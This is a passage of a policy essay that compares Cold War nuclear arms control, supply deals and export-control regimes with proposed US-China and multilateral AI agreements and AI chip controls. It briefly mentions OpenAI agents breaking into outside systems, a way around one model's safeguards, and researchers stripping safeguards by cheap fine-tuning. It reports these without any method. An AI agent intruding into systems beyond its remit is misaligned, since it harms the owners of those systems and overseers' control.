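| Arrangement | What both sides accepted | How one side could check the other |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | A link with a specified route, equipment and procedures | Regular test messages |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | No nuclear tests except underground | Fallout and other signs detectable from abroad |
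| NPT, July 1968 | No transfer of nuclear weapons or of control over them | Intelligence, plus IAEA safeguards in states without the bomb |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | A channel for incidents, with no published definition of an incident | Nothing announced |
| Understanding on military AI, November 2026, in the American account | Human involvement in major military operations | Nothing announced |

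The incident channel most closely resembles the hotline. Both respond to the fear that one side will mistake an accident for an attack, and neither requires a country to give up any capability. But the hotline agreement was more detailed. It named the cities the cable would pass through, and the link was working ten weeks later. More than six weeks after the September summit, Bessent still described the AI channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

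The channel would also be harder to use well than the early hotline was. In 1967 Johnson knew where his aircraft were and why he had sent them, but a government whose company has lost control of an AI agent may not know what the agent is doing, and may learn of the incident from its victims. A fast line to Beijing would then have limited use unless American companies reported such incidents quickly to Washington.

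A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. The American defence secretary then asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart over the secure telephone link their militaries had agreed on fifteen years earlier, but Beijing declined.

The understanding on military AI does not yet resemble the 1963 test ban, which left out underground tests because the negotiators could not check them. Human control is closer to those underground tests, since a foreign government cannot see from outside whether a person or a machine chose a target. The pledge could still have some value if officers on both sides treated it as a rule for their own systems, but neither government could rely on the other to keep it.

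An agreement like the one of 1968 would have the United States and China jointly keep dangerous AI from other states and groups. Trump's view is compatible with this. He described the two countries as the only leading players and suggested they could set up safeguards together, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Both governments also have reason to fear criminals and terrorists with capable models.

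But the gains from spreading the technology are much larger for AI than they were for nuclear weapons. American and Chinese companies earn money from AI and both governments use it to win partners, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union did not earn money by selling bombs. In the earlier calculation, *g* is closer to *d*, so collusion requires more patience. China would have to restrain companies that publish open-weight models, and the United States would have to restrain its own exporters. A narrower deal looks more plausible, such as one that kept both countries' companies from releasing the weights of models that could help someone make a biological weapon. The profit from such a release would be small compared with the harm either country might suffer.

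A joint effort to slow the spread of AI would also do little to prevent loss of control, which is most likely to happen in the two countries that would write the rules.

### The sceptics and the case for narrow steps

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official who thinks China is close enough to hope to catch up, told a panel that the September results may already be nearly as much as the relationship can support. Chan considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He adds that Trump is more willing to permit talks at all because he is confident in the American lead. A lead may therefore help domestically, by making talks look less like weakness, even if it gives the rival little reason to accept limits.

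The sceptics can also point to the latest American chip controls. The Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. A procurement executive at a Chinese technology company told the magazine Caixin that the industry had expected new restrictions but not so soon, according to Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. A government that has just had its access to chips restricted will naturally suspect that talks about the dangers of AI are another way to hold it back.

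Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seems to want to manage the risks together with China while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent said much the same from the American side, calling the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University does not expect any summit to change the basic American decision to compete.

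Yet the controls did not stop the meeting. Xi broke with decades of protocol to greet Trump at the airport, and the official Chinese account of their talks did not mention the new rules. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks Beijing wants to protect its relationship with Trump to prevent further controls. If she is right, American pressure has made China friendlier without making it more willing to accept limits on its AI.

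The 1960s also show that a technology embargo does not rule out arms control. The United States and its allies had restricted exports to the Soviet Union since the late 1940s, and the superpowers still concluded the test ban and the NPT. But those restrictions were long-established, and the Soviet Union did not need American supplies to make its bombs. Chinese AI companies, by contrast, depend on American chips, so each new export rule changes what China could gain or lose in the talks.

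Advocates of narrow steps accept much of this and want to keep ambitions low for now. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. Sisson thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. The two governments could begin by exchanging accounts of recent incidents, including those in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems.

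The hotline was agreed in 1963, the test ban followed within two months, and the NPT came five years later. This sequence seems to support the idea that narrow steps lead to larger ones, but the missile crisis had frightened both governments and could explain both the hotline and the test ban. The NPT also depended on the end of the quarrel over NATO's proposed nuclear fleet, which had little to do with the hotline or the test ban. Narrow steps are still worth taking, because a working incident channel would be useful even if nothing followed from it. They would be a poor choice only if they used up the political will for something larger, as the partial test ban may have done.

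The weakness of the US-China talks is that they currently depend on two men. According to The Straits Times, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem while both of them were in charge. Trump has two years left in office, the trade truce between the countries expires on 10 January 2027, and the new Congress may push for tighter chip controls. The cooperation of the 1960s outlasted the leaders who began it, partly because professional delegations in Geneva had a text to work on. The equivalent for the AI channel would be a written definition of an incident and a named office in each country. Neither would require the United States to give up any of its lead or China to accept staying behind.

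## Giving other states a reason to join

An understanding between the United States and China would still leave out more than 180 governments. Some of them host data centres or make parts for AI chips, and a criminal group could run a dangerous model from almost any of their countries. Few can realistically hope to lead in AI, so most will judge an agreement mainly by what they get for accepting its rules.

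In the nuclear case, the United States offered other states technology, protection and a say in the rules. It could also assure them that their neighbours would go without the bomb too, which required it to give up very little.

### Atoms for Peace

Eisenhower spoke to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, four months after the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device. He proposed that the nuclear powers give part of their uranium and fissile material (the kind that can sustain a chain reaction) to a new international agency, which would leave them less for bombs. The agency would guard the material and supply it for medicine, agriculture and electricity, especially in places short of power.

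Eisenhower also saw an advantage over the Soviet Union, writing in his diary two days later that the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Soviets and still improve its relative position. Soviet leaders were unenthusiastic. In 1954 Molotov warned the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that power reactors would spread the means to make bombs because they produce plutonium.

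The United States began sharing reactor technology before the International Atomic Energy Agency existed. Congress changed the law in 1954 to allow this, and by the early 1960s the government had signed agreements with nearly 40 countries. It offered to pay half the cost of a research reactor, and it trained foreign scientists at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. At a UN conference in Geneva in August 1955, American scientists presented formerly secret results and showed visitors a working reactor.

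Eight governments friendly to the United States started drafting the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1956 they brought in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil, which made the agency more widely acceptable but weaker. India's delegate, the physicist Homi Bhabha, objected to a draft that would have let the agency take charge of plutonium that states recovered from used fuel. The final text let states keep what they needed for peaceful work, under safeguards.

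The IAEA opened in 1957, but the nuclear powers deposited little in the fuel bank Eisenhower had proposed, and states that wanted fuel usually preferred to deal directly with the United States. The agency concentrated instead on safeguards and technical help. Backovsky and Bryson stress that its work covers medicine, agriculture and law enforcement as well as energy, so a country without nuclear power stations can still gain from membership.

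India received more help than most. Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States sold India the heavy water the reactor needed. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but it did not have to accept inspections. More than 1,100 Indian scientists and engineers trained in the United States between 1955 and 1974. The reactor started up in 1960, and India then built a plant to extract plutonium from its fuel, using a chemical process that the United States had made public.

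On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. India called it a "peaceful nuclear explosive" and said it had kept its promise. The American and Canadian governments had told India before the test that they did not accept this reading. Canada cut off nuclear cooperation, but the reactor, the plutonium and the trained people stayed in India.

Bhabha's programme was capable and ambitious, so India might have built a bomb without this help, though it would probably have taken longer. The suppliers' worst mistake was to accept a promise of peaceful use without agreeing on what "peaceful" meant and without any right to check that India was keeping it.

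### Whether civilian help leads to weapons

Researchers have studied whether India's case was typical. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of states signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk, and he concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

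Fuhrmann's result is hard to interpret because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek reactors and training, so the agreements may be partly a sign of its intentions rather than their cause. In *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to his article. Matthew Kroenig's own research points to a narrower danger. He found that states were more likely to acquire the bomb if they had received sensitive assistance, such as help in building a plant to enrich uranium or extract plutonium.

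Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, compared states that were generating nuclear power, or building reactors to do so, with states that were not. The states with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons. Among states that did pursue them, those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed.

Miller grants that a nuclear energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but he thinks it also creates political obstacles. A state that buys reactors abroad gives foreign intelligence services purchases to follow and sites to watch, and it usually has to accept safeguards. It also has more to lose from sanctions, because its power stations may depend on foreign fuel and parts. Governments created many of these obstacles because they expected energy programmes to spread the bomb, so he suggests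 that this expectation may have helped to prevent that spread.

The numbers behind this dispute are small. More than 15 countries have pursued nuclear weapons since the first power reactor started up in the 1950s, but only five of them, Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan, did so after starting an energy programme, according to *Nuclear energy programs do not increase likelihood of proliferation, study finds* (2017). Fewer countries had energy programmes, however, so the comparison has to be between yearly rates. A critical CleanTechnica article, *Self-Styled "Pro-Nuclear Environmentalists" In Denial About Connections Between Nuclear Power & Weapons*, cites a finding that the annual probability of starting a weapons programme was more than twice as high in countries with a power reactor in operation or under construction. This figure sounds very different from Miller's conclusion.

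With so few cases, a doubled risk can still be statistically insignificant. Suppose there were five starts in countries with energy programmes and ten in countries without, and that the yearly rate was twice as high with a programme. By a standard approximation, the 95 percent range for the true ratio would run from 2/*f* to 2*f*, where *f* = exp(1.96 × √(1/5 + 1/10)) ≈ 2.9, which is about 0.7 to 6. This calculation ignores other causes, such as a hostile neighbour, that a full analysis has to include. Miller's result therefore shows that energy programmes did not lead to weapons often enough for a clear effect to appear, not that they are harmless.

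Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, because they measured different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements of every kind, including those that provided only training or a research reactor, and India used that kind of help to build its first nuclear device. Miller counted power programmes, which are large and visible and depend on suppliers for decades. Help seems safest when the recipient continues to need the supplier.

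### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT turned the exchange of technology for restraint into general rules. In Article II, the non-nuclear members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons or seek help in making them. Article IV recognises every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits all members to negotiate towards disarmament.

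Article II is much more exact than the promises made in return. It forbids a specific act, and Article III adds safeguards to detect violations. Article IV doesn't say who must supply what, and non-nuclear members have complained ever since that Article VI sets no deadline.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, used the same agreements to study why states provide civilian nuclear help, and found that they mostly did so to strengthen allies and to court the enemies of their enemies. He found very little support for the idea that nonproliferation norms explained their choices. Suppliers therefore did not treat Article IV mainly as a reward for compliance, and a state that kept the treaty could not be sure of getting the technology. India received a great deal of it without joining.

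Article IV also lets members come close to building a bomb. According to Asterisk, "peaceful uses" may include a country's own plants for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, so a state can acquire most of what it needs for a weapon without breaking the rules. The United States has sometimes closed this gap by seeking stricter terms in its own supply agreements. According to Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, the United Arab Emirates gave up making nuclear fuel in a 2009 agreement, and Taiwan later did the same. Vietnam's 2014 agreement contained no such binding promise.

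A supplier can insist on strict terms only if buyers have few alternatives. Russia, France and South Korea also sell reactors, and a Belfer Center brief based on Miller's article warns that the decline of the American nuclear industry leaves the United States less able to use trade to promote nonproliferation. A leader in AI would face the same difficulty sooner, because free substitutes for its models are only about half a year behind them.

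For many members, the most valuable part of the NPT was probably their neighbours' signatures. Suppose that two neighbouring states are both safest if neither has the bomb, and that each then has a payoff of 0. A state that builds the bomb alone gets −10, because of the cost, and its neighbour gets −50. If both build it, each gets −30. A state that thinks its neighbour will refrain with probability *p* does better to refrain if −50(1 − *p*) > −10*p* − 30(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 2/3. An agreement that raises *p* above 2/3 is enough to stop the state from building, even if nobody pays it anything.

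Regional treaties provided more of this confidence. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco made Latin America and the Caribbean a zone free of nuclear weapons, and all 33 states in the region eventually signed it. Asterisk argues that by joining, a government could credibly show its neighbours that it was not seeking the bomb, and so avoid an arms race that none of them wanted.

This kind of reassurance would be weaker for AI. In the example, a state whose neighbour refrains is better off refraining too, because the bomb is useful only against an enemy. A country whose neighbour gave up advanced AI would still want it for its hospitals, factories and army. Reassurance could work for a narrow ban, such as one on releasing models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

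### Protection and pressure

Some states wanted a bomb because they feared an invasion, and civilian reactors could not make them feel safer. The United States could offer them a security guarantee, a promise to defend them, and then threaten to withdraw it if they tried to build a bomb.

West Germany promised in 1954, as part of joining NATO, not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil. It still explored developing them jointly with France and Italy in 1957 and 1958, until Charles de Gaulle ended the talks. By the 1960s more than 200,000 American soldiers were in the country. West Germany signed the NPT in November 1969. Gene Gerzhoy argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) that the threat of losing American protection did more to restrain West Germany than the protection itself. A change of government also helped, because the new chancellor, Willy Brandt, wanted better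 relations with the Soviet Union.

In South Korea, doubts about the American security guarantee helped to start a nuclear weapons programme. The United States withdrew about 20,000 soldiers in 1971, a third of its force there. President Park Chung-hee secretly began work towards a bomb and arranged to buy a plutonium extraction plant from France. The anti-nuclear group WISE International points out that nuclear power gave him a civilian reason for wanting the plant.

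The power programme also made South Korea easier to pressure. American officials warned Park that the French plant would endanger both the loans for his next nuclear power station and the alliance. He cancelled the purchase in January 1976. This is the mechanism Miller describes, although the threat to the alliance probably mattered more than the loans.

Taiwan began its nuclear weapons programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964, and bought a Canadian research reactor of the same type as India's CIRUS. Under American pressure, it promised in 1976 to stop work on extracting plutonium, but later resumed it in secret. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear official and CIA informant, fled to the United States, and Washington then made Taiwan shut the reactor down. Although the American defence treaty with Taiwan had ended eight years earlier, Taiwan gave way because it still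 relied on the United States for weapons and nuclear fuel.

All three governments depended heavily on the United States, so their cases are weak evidence about states that do not. Pakistan was harder to stop and eventually built the bomb. The United States cut off aid in 1979 because of Pakistan's enrichment programme, but restored the aid after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when it needed Pakistani help.

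In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for aid and for assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia that they would respect its borders. The assurances did not commit the United States to fight for Ukraine. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later and launched a full invasion in 2022. A government asked to give up something lasting in return for protection now has a strong reason to check exactly what it is being promised.

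The United States could threaten to stop defending allies that reject its AI rules, but few allies would expect it to abandon a country over the licensing of AI models. Offering protection against AI itself would be more proportionate. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations early access to its Mythos model to find weaknesses in their own software. By July 2026 the company planned to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Countries could receive such access in return for sharing their threat reports and following common safety rules. They would want assurance that the access would continue during a crisis, when they would need it most.

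### What a leader can take back

The table sorts possible AI offers by what a recipient could keep if it left the agreement or the leader cut it off. Hosted access means the model runs on the supplier's computers and the user sends requests over the internet.

| Offer | What the recipient keeps afterwards | Similar nuclear offer |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access to a model | The answers it has already received | Regular deliveries of reactor fuel |
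| Computing time in the leader's data centres | Anything it trained and downloaded | Enrichment done abroad |
| Chips in its own data centres | The chips, until they fail or become outdated | A research reactor |
| Model weights | A full working copy, permanently | Knowledge of how to extract plutonium |
| Training for engineers | Their skills | Training for nuclear scientists |

Even hosted access is not perfectly reversible, because users can distill the model. But the supplier can end access within hours and can see at least some of what users are doing. A government that gives away weights can do neither. A recipient's government may also change, as Iran's did. The United States supplied Tehran with a research reactor that started up in 1967, 12 years before the revolution. In 2010 the Islamic Republic cited this reactor's need for fuel as its reason for enriching uranium to 20 percent,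 a level much closer to weapons grade than power stations need.

Withdrawing a benefit does not guarantee that the recipient will comply. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's power station at Tarapur for 30 years. A 1978 US law made further deliveries conditional on India accepting safeguards at all its nuclear sites, and India refused. The United States stopped supplying the fuel, France took over in the early 1980s, and India kept its other sites closed to inspectors.

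Recipient states have good reason to want benefits that the leader cannot take back. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions (groups of data centres that rent out computing), and 30 of them offered the processors used for AI. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance. Most countries therefore have to either send their data abroad to use the best models or download smaller open-weight models and run them at home. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, considers open weights one of the most viable routes to AI under a country's own control.

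He warns that restricting open models without offering an alternative would push users towards smuggled chips, unsupervised copies and suppliers with laxer rules. His evidence that restrictions drive activity out of sight comes mainly from chip smuggling and from company employees who use forbidden AI tools, so it does not show how governments would behave. He also acknowledges that open weights are dangerous, citing experiments in which researchers removed a model's safeguards by retraining it on as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The researchers did this to a closed model as well as an open one, though the owner of a closed model can withdraw the retraining service.

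Gomes sees more promise in subsidised access to monitored computing, and in chips that can prove what software they are running. These chips could eventually let the leading state place model weights abroad and still enforce conditions on their use. Until such chips are reliable, hosted access is the better general offer. Its value to a recipient depends on how long they expect it to last.

If a government sees a constant chance *q* each year of permanently losing access to the leading state's AI systems, it can expect to keep access for 1/*q* years on average. That is 20 years if the chance is 5 percent and five years if it is 20 percent. Suppose that building a domestic alternative is worthwhile only if the government would otherwise lose access within ten years. The government would then rely on the leader at 5 percent and build its own system at 20 percent. One unexpected cutoff could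 raise its estimate from 5 to 20 percent.

### The suspension of June 2026

The US government imposed such a cutoff on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied both inside and outside the United States and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone, but its older models stayed available.

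The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration that found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish its evidence. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* called the order a major escalation, since American controls had for years focused on chips and tools rather than access to AI itself.

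Close allies got no special treatment at first. Britain and the European Union asked for exemptions, and TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* reported that Washington was not expected to grant the British request. American and EU officials discussed a "trusted partner" scheme but made no commitment. About two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. These were American companies and government agencies, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Axios reported that the department kept the power to withdraw access again.

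The suspension made conditional access look unreliable because the foreign users had not broken any condition. An offer of access in return for following safety rules implies that those who follow the rules will keep their access. In June the users lost it, without warning or any means of appeal, because of a suspected flaw in an American product. The order may not have been aimed mainly at foreigners. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* considers it plausible that the government wanted to stop Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls because they were the tool it had.

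A government needs the power to stop a dangerous model quickly, and any sensible safety agreement would include it. Anthropic supported such a power, provided the law required its use to be transparent and based on technical facts. Foreign governments would find a sudden stop easier to accept if they received the evidence for it, and if the restrictions applied equally to American users and ended for everyone at the same time.

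Commentators disagreed about the damage. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, compares it with the damage from Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance in 2013, when Kerry was acting secretary of commerce. European distrust of American technology companies lasted for years afterwards, and the EU's top court twice struck down arrangements for sending data to the United States. Kerry also mentions 46 countries that are funding some 135 projects to develop AI under national control. Many of those projects must have begun before June, so they are evidence of an earlier worry that the suspension made worse.

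Allied governments' actions were less dramatic than some of the commentary. Axios reported that the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica in late June, while the controls were still in force. The day after the controls ended, an EU spokesperson said the bloc wanted more talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* found that European and American cyber specialists still trusted each other because of years of joint operations.

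These governments were hedging rather than leaving the American system. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company that stands to gain from such hedging, told Axios that they would work with the system where they could and "build around what we can't". The United States can manage this while it sells AI commercially, but it is a more serious problem for a risk-reduction agreement, because each country that builds its own alternative has less to lose by breaking the rules.

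Nuclear suppliers found a partial answer to the same worry. In 2019 the IAEA received the first uranium for a fuel bank it owns in Kazakhstan, a small version of the one Eisenhower proposed in 1953. A member in good standing can buy from the bank if its normal supply fails for political reasons. For AI, the United States and its partners could set aside computing capacity in several countries and run approved models there. They would agree in advance on the grounds for cutting a member off and on who decides whether those grounds apply. The offer would be worth more than the access countries already buy because the United States would give up some of its freedom to act alone.

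### A coalition of democracies or open membership

The proposals for American leadership differ on which states should be able to join. In June 2026 Amodei called for a coalition of democracies that would coordinate regulation, share advanced chips with trusted partners and keep those chips from adversaries. He treated universal participation as a longer-term hope. O'Keefe would also start with democratic allies but let most other states join.

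In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026), a former UN official, objects that such a coalition would lack legitimacy because the states it expects to comply would have had no part in writing the rules. He notes that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only once, as recipients of benefits. Yet many are especially exposed, because their hospitals cannot absorb a sudden epidemic and their defences against cyberattacks are weak. Ryan also argues that inspectors need to see the places where the risks are, not all of which are in friendly countries.

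The main argument for a coalition is that a small group of like-minded states can agree sooner and share sensitive technology at less risk. An agreement open to everyone may have to settle for what its least willing member will accept. Ryan himself notes that verification may be too hard for a broad agreement to manage. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention after years of negotiation, and the talks collapsed. Ryan replies that the difficulty of verification is a reason to start designing inspections early. That is fair, but it does not explain why a larger group would find inspections easier to accept.

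Selecting members by their political system also takes time and causes quarrels. Bryson saw this happen in the Global Partnership on AI, which its founders regarded partly as a family of liberal democracies. According to Backovsky and Bryson, members at its 2022 meeting in Tokyo spent far too long trying and failing to persuade one member to accept a young democracy's application. Singapore, which few would call a liberal democracy, had by then become one of the most useful participants.

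The nuclear record gives a stronger reason not to limit membership to democracies. South Korea was a dictatorship when it cancelled the French plant, and Taiwan had only just ended martial law when it shut down its reactor. Argentina and Brazil were under military rule during much of their nuclear work. A nonproliferation agreement only for democracies would have excluded several of the states whose restraint mattered most. The NPT instead required a specific kind of conduct from its members, and its membership grew from 46 to 91 by 1975 and eventually to 191.

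A leading state can manage the real risk of sharing with unreliable governments by varying what it offers each member rather than restricting who can join. Any state that adopted the safety rules and let others verify its compliance could receive hosted access to models and technical help. Large shipments of chips would go only to states with a record of keeping them secure, and the weights of the most capable models would stay in the leading state. The agreement could begin with a few governments, as the NPT's drafting did, provided that they published the conditions for joining and applied them to every state.

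States that receive only hosted access would depend on the leader, so they have the most reason to want a say. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios after the June suspension that partners should take part in controlling such technologies "rather than having something that gets imposed". Members fill most of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board by regional election, and no country has a veto. The United States accepted a board without a veto in the 1950s, when it was the dominant supplier. It also accepted weaker safeguards to win over India, which then used a reactor outside those safeguards to make its first nuclear device. Governments drafting an AI agreement could avoid that outcome by making a few safety rules a condition of entry, while giving recipients a vote on later standards and on how to divide the benefits.

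## Restricting supply to states outside the agreement

A reward for joining an agreement is worth little if outsiders can get it too. Under several of the proposals for AI, members would therefore withhold advanced chips or models from non-members. The United States has organised similar restrictions since 1950, first to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union and later to slow the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles.

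### How supplier groups work

Exporting countries usually coordinate such refusals through a supplier group, an informal body without a treaty. Its members agree on a list of goods and knowledge to control. Each government writes the list into its own law and decides whether to license a sale. If it refuses one, it normally tells the other members so that the buyer can't get the same goods from them instead. Changing the list or admitting a new member requires consensus, so any member can block it.

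The table compares the four groups with the most useful lessons for AI. CoCom is short for the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls.

| Group | Members | What it lists | How it decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1950 to 1994 | 17 by the end: NATO without Iceland, plus Japan and Australia | Arms, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods | Unanimity, even for single exceptions | Slowed Soviet access to advanced technology, with leaks and frequent quarrels |
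| Nuclear Suppliers Group, since 1975 | Seven at first, including the Soviet Union; now 48, including China | Nuclear material and equipment; dual-use goods since 1992 | Consensus; members consult before making a sale that another has refused | Made safeguards a normal condition of supply, with an exception for India |
| Missile Technology Control Regime, since 1987 | Seven at first; now 35, including Russia but not China | Mainly missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and their parts | Consensus; members consult as above | Helped to end several missile programmes, but not North Korea's |
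| Wassenaar Arrangement, since 1996 | 33 at first; now 42, including Russia but not China | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | Consensus on the lists; members may make sales that others have refused | Lists that many countries copy, but slow to change since 2022 |

### American pressure on other suppliers

CoCom began when Western Europe depended on American aid. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end that aid for any country that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc. No president carried out the threat, and the Europeans could bargain over how much to embargo. In 1954 they got the list cut by about half. In 1957 Britain stopped applying the stricter controls CoCom had kept for China, and most other members followed.

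By the 1980s the United States had less influence over its allies. In June 1982 the Reagan administration barred foreign companies that used licensed American technology from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. The British and French governments ordered their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban in November. The United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union, which weakened its case for asking European manufacturers to give up their sales.

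Pressure on nuclear suppliers had mixed results. France backed out of selling Pakistan a plutonium extraction plant in 1978, but West Germany refused to cancel a 1975 deal with Brazil that included enrichment and plutonium extraction technology. Losing the French plant did not stop Pakistan, which had already begun work on enriching uranium. A. Q. Khan, an engineer who had worked for a Dutch company, brought home centrifuge designs, and Pakistani buyers ordered the parts from European companies. Many of these sales were legal because export control lists covered complete centrifuges but not their components.

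### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four large milling machines for shaping ship propellers. Kongsberg, an arms manufacturer owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controls. CoCom's rules barred exporting machines this precise, so the exporters described them to their governments as simpler models, then delivered them to a Leningrad shipyard in 1982 and 1983.

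An employee of the trading company that had arranged the sale reported it to CoCom in 1985. Japanese officials accepted Toshiba Machine's denial and acted only in 1987, after the United States pressed them with more evidence. American officials said smoother propellers would make Soviet submarines harder to hear. The extent of the machines' contribution is disputed, since Soviet submarines had started to become quieter before the machines arrived. Congress banned Toshiba Machine's products from the United States for three years, and Japan lengthened the prison terms for illegal exports.

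Each government had relied on what an exporter told it, and neither had decided to undercut the embargo. They didn't have much reason to check more carefully, because the companies earned the profit while the US Navy bore most of the harm. Norwegian police later found that companies in several other West European countries had also sold restricted machine tools to the Soviet Union.

### Where consensus brought deadlock

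CoCom's members dissolved it in March 1994 because the enemy it was meant to contain no longer existed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, admitted Russia and gave members no veto over each other's sales. If one member approves a dual-use sale that another has recently refused, it only has to report the sale. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Moscow has been able to hold up additions to the list of controlled goods and technologies. The United States and some of its allies have responded by adopting parallel new controls under their own laws, for example on quantum computers.

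India has been trying to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2016, but China has blocked it, objecting that India has not signed the NPT. In the Missile Technology Control Regime, the United States wanted looser rules for slower drones, partly because Chinese companies were selling armed drones to its customers in the Middle East. It could not get consensus, and in July 2020 it announced that it would interpret the rules more loosely on its own. A large group can therefore fail by leaving out new technology or by keeping controls that a powerful member no longer respects.

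### Conditions for effective denial

Supply restrictions work better when there are few suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 95 percent chance of stopping every forbidden sale in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* suppliers, the chance that at least one sale gets through is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 14 percent with three suppliers and 87 percent with 40.

The goods should also be hard to replace. In 1993, under American pressure, Russia agreed to sell India finished rocket engines that burn liquid hydrogen, but not the technology to make them. India did not fly its own version successfully until 2014. Pakistan had much less trouble getting centrifuge parts, because many workshops could make them.

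The pipeline dispute showed that allies cooperate more readily when the leader shares the cost. A clear purpose also matters, and it determines which states can take part. The Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group because it too wanted to keep other states from getting the bomb, but it could not have joined CoCom, which existed to restrict its access to Western technology.

### American controls on AI chips

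No supplier group covers AI chips. The United States has its own rules, and a few other governments have adopted partly matching ones. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, traces the present US system to a rule of 7 October 2022 that restricted advanced chips, computers containing them, and chipmaking equipment. The bureau, which handles US export controls, also claims authority over many foreign-made chips on the grounds that their makers use American technology.

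The 2022 rule identified powerful chips partly by how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon sold Chinese customers modified chips with slower connections, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. In October 2023 the bureau switched to a measure based on performance density, which is a chip's computing power relative to its size, and extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries through which chips might reach China. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) adds that the changes to the equipment controls were apparently meant to match new Dutch and Japanese controls.

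In 2019, under American pressure, the Netherlands began blocking ASML from selling its most advanced lithography machines to China. In 2023 it also began to require licences for some older models, and Japan did the same for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. Both countries used national rules, so they did not need Russia's agreement, as they would have for a change to the Wassenaar export control list. These controls are costly for the allies, since China still accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024.

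Taiwan, where TSMC is based, belongs to none of the supplier groups. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of American rules. In 2024 investigators found a TSMC chip inside a Huawei AI processor, apparently ordered through another Chinese company. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that TSMC had made more than two million such chips. As in the Toshiba Machine case, the control had depended on an honest description of the order. Taiwan put Huawei on its own export control list in June 2025.

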